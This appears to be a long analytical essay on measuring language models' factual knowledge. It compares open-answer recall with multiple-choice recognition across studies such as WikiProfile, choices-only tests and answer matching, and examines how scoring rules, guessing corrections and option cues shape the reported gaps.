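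*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) makes the test stricter by changing the list of options each time it repeats a question. It turns each five-option question into 26 versions by shuffling the options, splitting them into pairs, or replacing some with "none of the above". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored at least ten percentage points lower when it had to answer every version correctly. If such a rule applied only to the multiple-choice form, the recognition-only cell would shrink and the generation-only cell would grow.

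The test also needs a rule for scoring vague answers. Calderon and colleagues exclude them from a question's score, so a model that answers correctly once and evades the question seven times gets a perfect score. This has little effect in their data, where vague answers make up less than 5% of responses, but it could have a larger effect for a model that often declines to answer.

Grading errors mostly affect the open form, because a program can reliably read the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Rejecting a right answer may put the fact in the recognition-only cell. Repeated sampling reduces the effect of occasional grading errors, but not of a grader that rejects the same wording every time. Calderon and colleagues compared graders built on two different models and found that they agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. In one disagreement, only one grader accepted a model's answer of "Approximately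 160 million units" to a question about iPhone sales, where the reference answer was 159.2 million.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, had three models grade 850 open answers from chatbots with web search. All three gave the same verdict on 805, and accuracy ranged only from 70.2% to 71.1% depending on the grader. Graders that agree could still share errors, so people should check some of the results, especially for facts that a model gets right in only one form. Calderon and colleagues reviewed 237 facts for which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 because the questions were poor.

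### Comparing drops from different starting points

Some experiments measure both abilities before and after a change to the model, such as pruning, which removes some of its weights. Raw drops are then hard to compare because the two forms start at different accuracies. Headroom normalization divides each drop by the accuracy that the model could have lost. One way to calculate this is:

normalized drop = (before − after) / (before − chance)

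If open accuracy falls from 40% to 30% and four-option multiple-choice accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, the multiple-choice drop is larger in percentage points. As a fraction of the starting accuracy above chance, the open drop is slightly larger, at 0.25 (10/40) against 0.23 (15/65).

Wen and colleagues use a measure of this kind to study pruning. They report mean drops of 0.21 for open answers, 0.10 when the model writes an answer after seeing the options, and 0.05 with option scoring. The measured loss of recognition is therefore twice as large when the model has to write its choice as it is with option scoring. Normalization puts the drops on one scale, but researchers still have to choose which form of recognition to measure.

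### What matched questions show in people

Both mismatches also occur in people who answer the same questions in both forms. van Wijk and colleagues randomly assigned 375 medical students in two courses to take either the open or the multiple-choice questions first. Among those who took the open questions first, the median student failed to produce the right answer but then chose it on about 20% of the questions, and produced it but then failed to choose it on about 4%.

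The researchers did not correct for guessing. In one course, students who took the open questions first missed about 48% of them, and the median student got about 21% right only in multiple-choice form. With the correction for four options, roughly 9 of those 21 percentage points would be due to luck. This estimate is approximate because it combines an average with a median and assumes that students guessed at random.

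Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, combined three studies, including this one. Across all six groups of students, the difference between the two forms was not statistically significant. Scores on open questions were 0.86 standard deviations lower after they excluded one study with the opposite result. That study was also the only one of the three whose investigators marked the open answers by hand.

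One test format can be harder than another and still measure the same ability. *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) compared open and multiple-choice versions of the same mathematics and verbal questions among 199 eighth-grade students. The format made little difference to what the mathematics questions measured, but there was weak evidence that the open verbal questions measured something different from the multiple-choice ones. *Do Constructed-Response and Multiple-Choice Questions Measure the Same Thing?* used results from introductory economics classes and concluded that the two formats measure different things. The part of students' open-question scores that their multiple-choice answers could not explain helped predict their results in a later exam and in other courses.

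These equivalence studies mainly test whether both forms measure the same differences between students. A multiple-choice test could be easier for everyone than an open-question test and still rank them in the same order. Suzgun and colleagues found this pattern in the six chatbots they tested, which all scored lower on open questions but kept the same ranking. So two forms can be equivalent for ranking test-takers even if every test-taker recognizes many facts that they cannot recall.

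## What same-fact tests find in current models

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, to separate the facts a model never learned from those it learned but fails to produce. It has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with ten tasks for each fact. Every fact links two things, such as a band and its bassist. A direct question asks for the one that comes later in the Wikipedia text, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes first. The page on Love and Money names the band before its bassist, Bobby Paterson, so the direct question asks for the bassist and the reverse question asks for the band. The Boardwalk question about Oasis is also a reverse question.

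Two of the ten tasks test whether the model has encoded the fact. In one, the model is given the Wikipedia text up to the word before the answer, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it. In the other, it is given the same passage with a direct question in place of the unfinished sentence. Four tasks are open questions without the passage, two direct and two reverse. Each pair has one version close to Wikipedia's wording and one in conversational English. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

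Each task has the pass mark described earlier, more than half of eight tries. Two rules then turn these results into a verdict on the fact:

- The model has encoded the fact if it passes at least one of the two passage tasks.
- The model knows the fact if it passes all four open questions.

Calderon and colleagues ran the tasks on 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without thinking (text that a model generates to work towards an answer before giving it). They tested encoding only without thinking, to make it harder for a model to infer the answer from other facts.

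Based on the results, each fact falls into one of five profiles. A model may recall an encoded fact directly, recall it only with thinking, or fail to recall it either way. If it has not encoded the fact, it usually fails the open questions too, but sometimes passes them with thinking. The table shows the three profiles for encoded facts in nine of the models, as percentages of all gradable facts. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of encoded facts that the model recalls directly.

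| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Direct recall among encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47 |
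| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6 |

The paper's main claim is that the strongest models have encoded 95–98% of the facts but cannot directly recall between a quarter and a third of them. Its introduction puts the unrecalled share at 25–33% and the results section at 26–34%. The table supports the second range, with 25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. The ICML 2026 abstract by Calderon and colleagues repeats the encoding figure but gives none for direct recall. GPT-5.2 falls outside both ranges. It encodes fewer of the facts than GPT-5 and directly recalls fewer, although it is the newer model.

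The four Gemma 3 models range from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of facts that the model has not encoded and cannot answer falls from 85% to 23%, while the share that is encoded but not directly recalled rises from 13.5% to about 40%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling increases what a model stores without necessarily improving its access to it. But the share of encoded facts that the model recalls directly also rises with size, from 6% to 47%. Unrecalled facts become more common in the larger Gemma models because those models encode so many more facts.

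### How much the definitions contribute

A model could pass the passage tasks by guessing the answer from the passage, so Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to filter out passages that gave it away. They told Gemini to reject a passage that gives the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz and then asks for a country beside it, since "Iran" is easy to guess. But they told it to accept two passages whose answers a well-read person could also guess. One describes a stadium in Athens and breaks off before "first modern Olympics", and the other lists a novelist's honors and breaks off before "Pulitzer Prize for Fiction".

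The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, reproduced only 14% of the facts when given the same passages, so most passages do not give away the answer on their own. This limits how much guessing can explain, but a frontier model can guess better because it knows much more about prizes, stadiums and bands. Encoding stays near saturation in the frontier models even when the pass mark requires almost every gradable answer to be right, but a model that makes the same good guess each time would also pass. A better control would use passages about events after a model's training ended, where every right answer must come from inference or luck.

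The two rules also create a gap by themselves, since it is easier to pass at least one task out of two than four out of four. Suppose a model has a 92% chance of passing each of the six tasks, with or without the passage, and its results are independent. It would encode 99% of facts (1 − 0.08²) and know 72% of them (0.92⁴). Those figures are close to Gemini 3 Pro's, even though the passage makes no difference in this example.

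GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it has encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but it passes all four for only about 65%. If success in one direction were unrelated to success in the other, that figure would be 61%. If every fact that failed the direct questions also failed the reverse ones, it would be 74%. Results for the same fact are unlikely to be fully independent, but the actual figure is much closer to the 61% expected under independence.

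GPT-5 therefore falls short on both the direct and reverse questions for only about 8% of its encoded facts, on only the reverse questions for about 18%, and on only the direct questions for about 9%. When asked the reverse questions, it reliably produces more than half of the facts that the paper counts as encoded but not directly recalled.

The passage tasks offer the fairest comparison with the direct questions because they always ask for the same answer. By this comparison, GPT-5 fails on at most 17% of its encoded facts when the passage is removed, half the share under the four-question rule. Even this comparison is uneven, because GPT-5 has to pass only one of the two passage tasks but both direct questions. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 tests comparing formal and conversational phrasings and found no significant differences. If the two phrasings are equally hard, and failing one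 does not make failing the other less likely, GPT-5 would fail a single direct question for between 9% and 17% of its encoded facts. If passing either phrasing were enough, the range would be 1% to 17%.

Requiring a model to pass all four questions is a reasonable standard for dependable knowledge, since a person who can name a band's bassist but can't name the band when given the bassist knows the fact only partly. But the 26–34% figure is how often a model fails at least one of the four questions, so it overstates the share of facts that a model can produce only when it sees the original passage.

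### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compare facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages (popular facts) with facts from the least-viewed fifth (rare facts). Gemini 3 Pro has encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Among the facts it has encoded, it directly recalls 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. The gap between popular and rare facts is therefore 5 points for encoding and 21 for recall. The recall gap is substantially larger than the encoding gap in ten of the 13 models, all but the three smallest Gemma models.

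The authors infer that models have stored most rare facts but struggle to retrieve them. One of their rules requires a model to pass all four questions about a fact, while the other requires it to pass only one of two. These rules would exaggerate the contrast between storage and retrieval even if rare facts were only slightly harder on every task. If a model had a 96% chance of passing each task for a popular fact and an 89% chance for a rare one, and the results were independent, the share of facts for which it passed all four questions would drop from 85% to 63%. The share for which it passed at least one of two would drop only from 99.8% to 98.8%. The difference in size between the two gaps is therefore weak evidence for a special problem with retrieval.

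Gemini 3 Pro has failed to encode 5.5% of the rare facts. It has encoded another 35% but fails at least one open question about each of them. If success with the passage reflects memory rather than guessing, missing facts account for only a small part of the model's trouble with obscure subjects. However, Wikipedia is a favorable source for this test because developers are likely to train on it heavily, and a rare fact there may still be better covered than one that appears only in a local newspaper.

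Reverse questions allow a cleaner comparison of generation and recognition because the same rule applies to both. A model must pass both phrasings of a question, whether it is open or multiple-choice and whichever direction it runs. On open questions, 12 of the 13 models do worse in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, nine models do better in reverse and the other four do about equally well in both directions. The pattern for open questions remains when Calderon and colleagues include facts the model has not encoded, and when they compare only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

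A model trained on text of the form "A is B" often cannot generate the answer to a question that gives B and asks for A, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the model has the association in both directions but fails to recall it in one. They argue that if the model had learned the link in only one direction, reverse questions would also be hard in multiple-choice form, and they are not.

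A list of options also gives a model another way to reach the answer. Without options, a model asked which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again has to recall the band from the bassist's name. If "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can start from the band's name, as the Wikipedia text does, and check whether it leads to Paterson. This requires only an association from the band to Paterson, so the multiple-choice result shows that the model has learned the fact in some usable form, but not that it has learned it in both directions.

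The same route would explain why a model can answer "Yes" to a candidate it cannot produce. Thinking could also help with reverse questions this way, since a model can write down several possible bands and then check each in the familiar direction. With thinking, GPT-5's pass rate rises by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which narrows the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

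The wrong options could also have made the reverse questions easier. In the Love and Money example, one of the wrong options for the reverse question is Friends Again, which the question itself rules out. Calderon and colleagues did not match the wrong options for difficulty across the two directions.

### Index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues tested newer models on facts that vary in how much people write about them. For each year from 2002 to 2024, they sampled 100 closing values of the S&P 500 index, 50 final scores of NBA games, and 40 sets of winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. For each fact they asked one open question and two validator queries, one with the true value and one with a false value. The false index values were up to 2% off, the false scores differed by 1 to 10 points, and the false lottery results had two of the five main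 numbers changed.

The models were GPT 5.4 and its mini and nano versions from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from Google. Davidson and colleagues describe three stages that depend on coverage. With very little coverage, a model can neither generate nor validate a fact. With more, it can validate the fact but not generate it, and with enough it can do both. Older events tend to fall in the first two stages and recent ones in the third. Index values reach the third stage earliest, while lottery numbers do not fully reach it for any year. The same researchers saw the stages occur in this order when they taught invented facts to smaller models.

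The three kinds of fact differ in answer length as well as coverage. An index value is one number and a basketball score is two, while a lottery answer requires five numbers and a "mega ball". A longer answer gives a model more chances to make an error, however much text about it the model has seen. Approximate knowledge also helps more with verdicts than with open questions. A model that remembers the index to within half a percent can reject many of the false values, but it must produce the right figure to answer the open question.

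The table gives results averaged over the three kinds of fact, at low reasoning effort. The last column estimates how many facts each model recognizes, using the yes/no correction described earlier (true values accepted minus false values accepted).

| Model | Generated | True values accepted | False values rejected | Estimated recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 65% |
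| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 25% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | Below zero |

Davidson and colleagues report raw gaps of 18 to 39 percentage points for these models, calculated as balanced accuracy minus generation accuracy. After correcting for the different chance levels, average generation and recognition scores are almost equal in the four of the six models that generate best. GPT 5.4 nano has the largest raw gap, but its verdicts are worse than random, so the gap is not a sign of hidden knowledge.

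The same problem affects their finding that distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, widens the gap. The raw gap grows from 18 points in the largest Gemini model to 31 in the smallest, but the corrected recognition estimates fall roughly in line with generation. The smaller Gemini models are more inclined to say yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts true values about as often as it rejects false ones, while Flash Lite's acceptance rate for true values is 22 points higher than its rejection rate for false ones.

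Some failures to generate were refusals. All of the GPT 5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused some lottery questions, but no model refused a validator query. A refusal may hide a best guess that the model would have revealed in answer to a yes/no question.

A model's verdict can depend on its guesses about the test. In two responses about lottery numbers, Gemini 3.1 Pro relied on such guesses rather than on memory of the draw. In one, it reasoned that statements in such prompts are often taken from real records, and treated the numbers as accurate. In the other, it decided that such specific numbers were probably invented to test for hallucination, and treated them as false.

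### A disagreement over a 2013 game

Recognition and generation can be equal on average but still differ for some facts. Davidson and colleagues use the example of a disagreement about the final score of a 2013 NBA game. For games from about that time, GPT 5.4 at low effort produces the correct score 50% of the time, accepts it 80% of the time, and rejects a false score 88% of the time. Subtracting the 12% of false scores it accepts from the 80% gives an estimated recognition rate of 68%, which is 18 points higher than its generation rate.

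Suppose that Alice and Bob each ask the model whether their own score is correct. Four outcomes are possible:

| | Bob's false score rejected | Bob's false score accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's true score accepted** | 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% | 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6% |
| **Alice's true score rejected** | 0.20 × 0.88 = 17.6% | 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% |

Alice therefore wins outright 70% of the time and Bob 2.4% of the time. These products assume that the model's verdicts on the two scores are independent, meaning that accepting the true score makes it neither more nor less likely to accept the false one. The three published rates are not enough to test this assumption. Without it, they imply only that Alice wins between 68% and 80% of the time and that Bob's win rate is 68 percentage points lower than hers.

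Bob would win more often under one plausible form of dependence. Suppose that the model recognizes the score of 68% of the games and judges both claims about them correctly. For the other 32%, it accepts each score 37.5% of the time, whether true or false. This reproduces the published rates of 80% and 88%, but Alice wins 75.5% of the time and Bob 7.5%, about three times as often as under independence. If instead the model tended to accept or reject both scores together, Bob would win less than 2.4% of the time.

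When asked the open question, the model gives Alice's correct score half the time and almost never gives Bob's, since there are many possible scores and it will rarely happen to name his. This makes the open question a much better guide than a coin flip, although Davidson and colleagues call it one because the model answers correctly half the time. Asking about both scores raises Alice's share to about 70% but introduces a small chance that the model supports Bob.

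Asking a second model is a weaker check than it might seem. Across the three kinds of fact, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false value more often than they would if their errors were independent. They did so in 40% of cases for lottery numbers and in only 3% for index values, though that 3% was 3.3 times the expected rate.

### Why thinking helps in one test and not the other

In WikiProfile, by thinking, models trained to do so recover 40–65% of the encoded facts that they do not recall directly. For GPT-5, thinking recovers 21.5 of the missing 33.7 percentage points, or 64%. Calderon and colleagues instead prompted GPT-4.1 and the Gemma models to reason step by step, which recovered less, at 34% for GPT-4.1 and 21% for Gemma 3 27B.

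They consider three explanations. Thinking might make the model's answers more varied, so a right one appears more often. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might produce clues that help the model recall a stored fact, much as recalling Oasis's early days in Manchester could help it recall the Boardwalk.

In most of the models trained to think, thinking increased both the number of questions with at least one right answer in eight and the number with almost all answers right. Greater variety in the answers could explain the first increase but not the second, which is evidence against variety as the main explanation for these models. In the three larger Gemma models, step-by-step prompting made the models more likely to get a question right occasionally but less likely to get it right consistently, as greater variety would.

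The evidence against inference is less direct. In models trained to think, thinking recovers less than 20% of the facts they have not encoded, compared with 40–65% of the facts they have encoded. Since each fact takes only a single step, Calderon and colleagues consider help with recall the simpler explanation. But unencoded facts may also be harder to infer, because a model that lacks a fact may lack the related facts too. For the strongest models, the comparison also relies on few unencoded facts. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts, and thinking recovers about six of them.

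Davidson and colleagues find almost no such benefit. Moving from low to medium reasoning effort changes generation accuracy by no more than one percentage point in any of the six models, and GPT 5.4 stays at 45%.

The scoring rules explain part of the contrast. When a model must answer four questions correctly to be counted as knowing a fact, small improvements add up. Raising its chance on each question from 92% to 97% would increase the share of facts it knows from 72% to 89%, if its results were independent. But GPT-5's improvements of 12 points on pairs of direct questions and 19 points on pairs of reverse questions are too large to come mainly from scoring, and no scoring rule would turn the flat results of Davidson and colleagues into gains of that size.

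The two studies also start from different baselines. Calderon and colleagues compare a thinking budget of zero with the default setting, while Davidson and colleagues compare two settings that both allow thinking, and tell their models to reason before answering. If the first few sentences of thinking provide most of the help with recall, Davidson and colleagues' low setting would already include it. More thinking did not improve recall in their study, but it considerably changed the models' answers to yes/no questions. GPT 5.4 mini went from accepting 71% of true values to 91%, and from 46% of false values to 57%.

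The type of fact is an equally plausible explanation. Thinking about a band's home city, members and early concerts can bring up the name of a club. Writing about an ordinary Tuesday in 2006 is unlikely to lead a model to the exact closing value of a stock index, and it cannot lead the model to a set of lottery numbers. The models may also never have encoded some of these numbers. Davidson and colleagues did not test for encoding, so the failures they recorded could include many unencoded facts, which thinking rarely recovers in WikiProfile.

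The results do not show how much each difference matters. Asking both sets of questions with thinking off, at low effort and at medium effort would separate the effect of the baseline from that of the type of fact. Adding a passage task for the scores and index values would show which of them the models had encoded. For now, the evidence supports the claim that thinking helps recent models recall facts from Wikipedia, most of all when the question is reversed or the subject is obscure, but not that it helps them recall stored facts in general.

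### News questions answered with web search

Both of these studies test what a model can produce from memory, and every commercial model in them comes from Google or OpenAI. Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots from a wider range of companies, but these chatbots could search the web. They gave Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini questions based on BBC News reports in six languages. They asked the questions from April 6, 2026 in both five-option multiple-choice and open-ended form.

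This produced 850 pairs of answers. Five of the chatbots answered all 150 questions and Gemini 3 Pro answered 100, so the pairs cover far fewer than 850 separate facts. Accuracy was 86.9% with answer options and 70–71% without them. Correcting for the one-in-five chance of guessing right lowers the multiple-choice score to about 84% and leaves a gap of about 13 points. Before that correction, the drop was smallest for Gemini 3 Pro, at 11 points, and largest for GPT-4o mini, at 22.

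When a chatbot fails to recall a fact in this setting, the cause is often a failed search. Suzgun and colleagues classified the errors from their main two-week test, which used only multiple choice, and attributed 71.5% of them to finding no useful source or finding one with different details. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources gave 10–12%. A chatbot that finds only the English sources will probably give their figure when asked an open question. If the options include 7% but not 10–12%, it can infer that its figure is wrong and has a chance to correct it.

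Answer options help even without a web search. In a separate test with web access turned off, the chatbots chose the right answer to 51–61% of questions, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Their training had ended before the news broke, so they cannot have remembered most of these events, although some questions asked about older background facts. Much of their success must have come from judging which option was most plausible. The 13-point gap therefore combines better searching, clues from the options and some memory, so it cannot be used to estimate how many facts the models have stored but fail to recall.

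## Right choices made without knowing the answer

A model can choose the right answer without having learned the fact, as the news test without web access suggested. Every such choice makes recognition look better than it is. The right option may stand out regardless of the question. The model may also rule out the wrong options, or know only something about the answer, such as its century or nationality.

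### Choosing with the question removed

The simplest way to look for cues in the options is to delete the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four open models, Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2. After 5 to 25 solved examples in the same form, the models received only the lettered options from ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues).

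Choices-only accuracy is the share of items a model gets right this way. The majority baseline is the score from always giving the letter that is most often correct, about 25% with four options. The models beat this baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The highest score was 58.5%, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline. Larger models tended to score higher.

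HellaSwag is a special case because people wrote its right answers and a model wrote its distractors, so the difference in style may be enough. T5, an older and smaller model, reached 72.1% on HellaSwag after training on the options alone. The same training left it near the baseline on ARC, which suggests that the larger models were using general knowledge there, not just patterns of wording. (ARC also has far fewer questions to train on.)

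Balepur and colleagues (2024) tested three explanations for the high scores, one of which was that the models had memorized the test. The researchers restored the question but made the options useless by printing the right answer next to all four letters, leaving the options blank, or omitting them. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and the models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin. This is good evidence that the models had not memorized the letters, but the experiment would not detect a model that remembered the wording of the right answer without its position.

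Another explanation was that some options look true on their own. To test this, the researchers showed each option separately, still without the question, and asked whether it was true or false. They turned the four verdicts into the score the model would get if it guessed among the options it had called true:

- 1/k if it accepted k options, including the right one
- 0 if it accepted some options but not the right one
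- 1/4 if it accepted none

On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four together. They must have gained something from comparing the options, as a person might pick out the one even number among several odd ones. On HellaSwag, judging the options separately worked better for Mixtral and Phi-2.

The models might also have worked out the missing question. One ARC question is which of four things will decay fastest when thrown away: a glass bottle, a metal can, a plastic bottle or an apple core. Given only the options, Mixtral proposed a question about which is most likely to be biodegradable, and chose the apple core. In this test, each model wrote a question for the options and then answered it. Accuracy on ARC and MMLU was close to the choices-only score, and in 11 of 12 cases the model's own question helped more than a random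 one. Among 43 ARC items for which Llama 2 wrote an answerable question and chose correctly, 42% of its questions meant the same as the original. When it chose wrongly, none of its questions did.

Inferring the question from the options works much better on some tests than on others. The four objects in the decay question suggest what the examiner wants to know. A list of Blur, Oasis, Pulp and the Stone Roses suggests a question about British bands, but gives little hint that it is about the Boardwalk club. Choices-only accuracy on science questions is therefore a poor estimate of how much the options reveal in a test of names, and an examiner has to measure choices-only accuracy on the items in use.

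### What models do when they can read the question

A model that can choose the right answer without seeing the question may still use the question when it is given. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested this with a contrast set, which pairs questions that have the same options but different answers. For example, two questions might both offer "the sun" and "the rain", with the sun correct for one and the rain for the other. A model that uses only the options would give the same answer to both and score 50%.

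Balepur and Rudinger assembled 820 such questions from six commonsense and science benchmarks and gave them to 12 models, with the questions included. The models ranked almost the same as on the original benchmarks. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten, which means that about four of the 66 pairs of models changed order with five examples and about three with ten. They conclude that no model owed its rank mainly to cues in the options.

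That conclusion is only about how the models rank. If cues gave every model ten extra points, removing them would leave the order unchanged, even though the cues had made the recognition-only cell too large for every model. Models that ranked higher on the original benchmarks also tended to have higher choices-only accuracy, so we would expect a stable order even if cues contributed to the scores.

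Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the choices-only test on 12 newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They used 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. All the models scored well above chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning before answering raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With the question included, it helped in 25 (the paper's introduction gives 27). More reasoning effort made GPT-5 Mini's reasoning longer but improved its choices-only score only slightly.

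The models' written reasoning offers some evidence of how they chose, and the researchers classified 180 examples of it from three models on ARC. The models recalled facts about the options, discarded false ones, looked for patterns, and guessed the question. They sometimes relied on shallow cues, more often in wrong answers than in right ones. One model, for example, picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose correctly and 9% if it chose wrongly. The researchers treat the reasoning as soft evidence because it may not be what produced the answer. Another model could predict the choice from the reasoning more than 90% of the time, but this shows only that the two were consistent.

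In one test question, the model had to choose which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction from a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the four options, without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. To test this cue directly, the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, and Gemini incorrectly chose the glass bottle.

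When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Cohere's Command R answered SuperGPQA questions without reasoning, they scored about as well seeing only the answer options as they did seeing the question too. Nearly all of their success without reasoning could therefore have come from the options. With reasoning, they scored noticeably higher when they could see the question.

### How much the options give away

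Without training, a prompted model may overlook cues it could learn to use. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items not used in training. The last column of the table shows the results corrected for chance, as described earlier.

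| Benchmark | Options | Choices-only accuracy after training | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 93% | 91% |

Adding options does not necessarily remove the cues. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra distractors, and its corrected score is nearly twice as high as MMLU's. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to have fewer such problems. Without the question, models that receive only a prompt score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model scored higher.

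Some of the cues are easy to see. In one biology item from MMLU-Pro, the right option lists six cell components and is much longer than the others. In an item about the change in entropy of a gas, nine options are in joules per kelvin and the right answer is 0 with no unit. But Gemma 3 27B did not use this cue when Chandak and colleagues gave it the entropy question with all ten options. It calculated 2.88 J/K and chose the nearest value, 3.2 J/K.

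The figures in the table therefore measure how well a model can use cues in the options after training on similar items, which can be much more than it uses them in an ordinary test. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone with that training and 23% without it. The 23% is the better guide to how many of its right choices in an ordinary test might come from cues.

### From a list to a free answer

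Removing the options removes the cues, but someone then has to grade the written answers. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a second model receives the question, the written answer and a reference answer, and checks whether the two answers match. This is easier than judging an answer without a reference, which requires the judge to work out the correct answer. They tested both methods on a mathematics benchmark where a program could check the results, and used Scott's π to measure how closely each method agreed with the program. A π of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 as a matcher but 0.72 as a judge without the reference.

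For Qwen2.5-7B, the agreement between multiple-choice and written results on the same questions was only 0.26. In 85% of the mismatches, the model chose the right option but wrote a wrong answer. These are recognition-only results, though for calculations rather than facts. When the model instead saw each option separately and had to accept only the right one, its accuracy fell to about 50%, close to the 52% for written answers. Agreement between the two formats was still only 0.43, which implies that they gave different results on more than a quarter of the questions.

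They also compared the two forms on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Many questions depended on their options, so human graders kept only those that were specific enough and had a single answer, which left 126 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. On these, accuracy fell by more than 20% when the models had to write their answers, and the best models scored 60%. If that drop is in percentage points, the best models scored at least 80% with four options, or about 73% after correction for guessing, which would leave a gap of at least 13 points.

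Many of the remaining questions require calculation, so this gap does not measure how many facts the models recognized but could not recall. The options also help in a way unrelated to memory. Chandak and colleagues observed that models usually begin a multiple-choice question by working out their own answer. If that answer is not among the options, the models can tell it is wrong, as in the question about Indian sailors, and they try again or check the options one by one.

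### Choosing by elimination

A model that checks each option in a multiple-choice question should be able to rule some out. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, tested this ability with two-option questions from four commonsense and science benchmarks. They asked GPT-3.5 and several sizes of Llama 2 and Falcon to name the right option in one prompt and the wrong one in another. Both tasks require the same knowledge, since identifying one option also identifies the other.

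Every model did worse at naming the wrong option than the right one, on every benchmark. GPT-3.5 fell from 89.0% to 77.8% on CommonsenseQA, and Llama 2 70B fell from 93.8% to 67.7% on OpenBookQA. Llama 2 13B named the wrong option in only 26.6% of ARC questions and gave the right option in the other 73.4%. It could usually tell the options apart but did not follow the instruction to reject one. Low scores on this task therefore underestimate how well a model can rule out wrong options.

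The mistakes add up when a model removes several options in turn. Llama 2 70B answered 81.4% of five-option CommonsenseQA questions correctly when it chose directly, and 70.6% when it first removed three options. The 13B version's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 9.2% because it kept discarding the right answer. Both models are from 2023. The newer models in the choices-only study sometimes discarded false options without being told to.

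Another approach leaves the elimination to a program. *PoE* (Ma and Du, 2023) had Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, score every option. The program masked the options with below-average scores, and the model then chose from the rest. This beat ordinary multiple-choice prompting on five of eight tasks. The largest gains were on logical reasoning, where accuracy on one task rose from 60.2% to 72.2%. On four other tasks, which depended on commonsense or social knowledge, the method did slightly worse than ordinary prompting.

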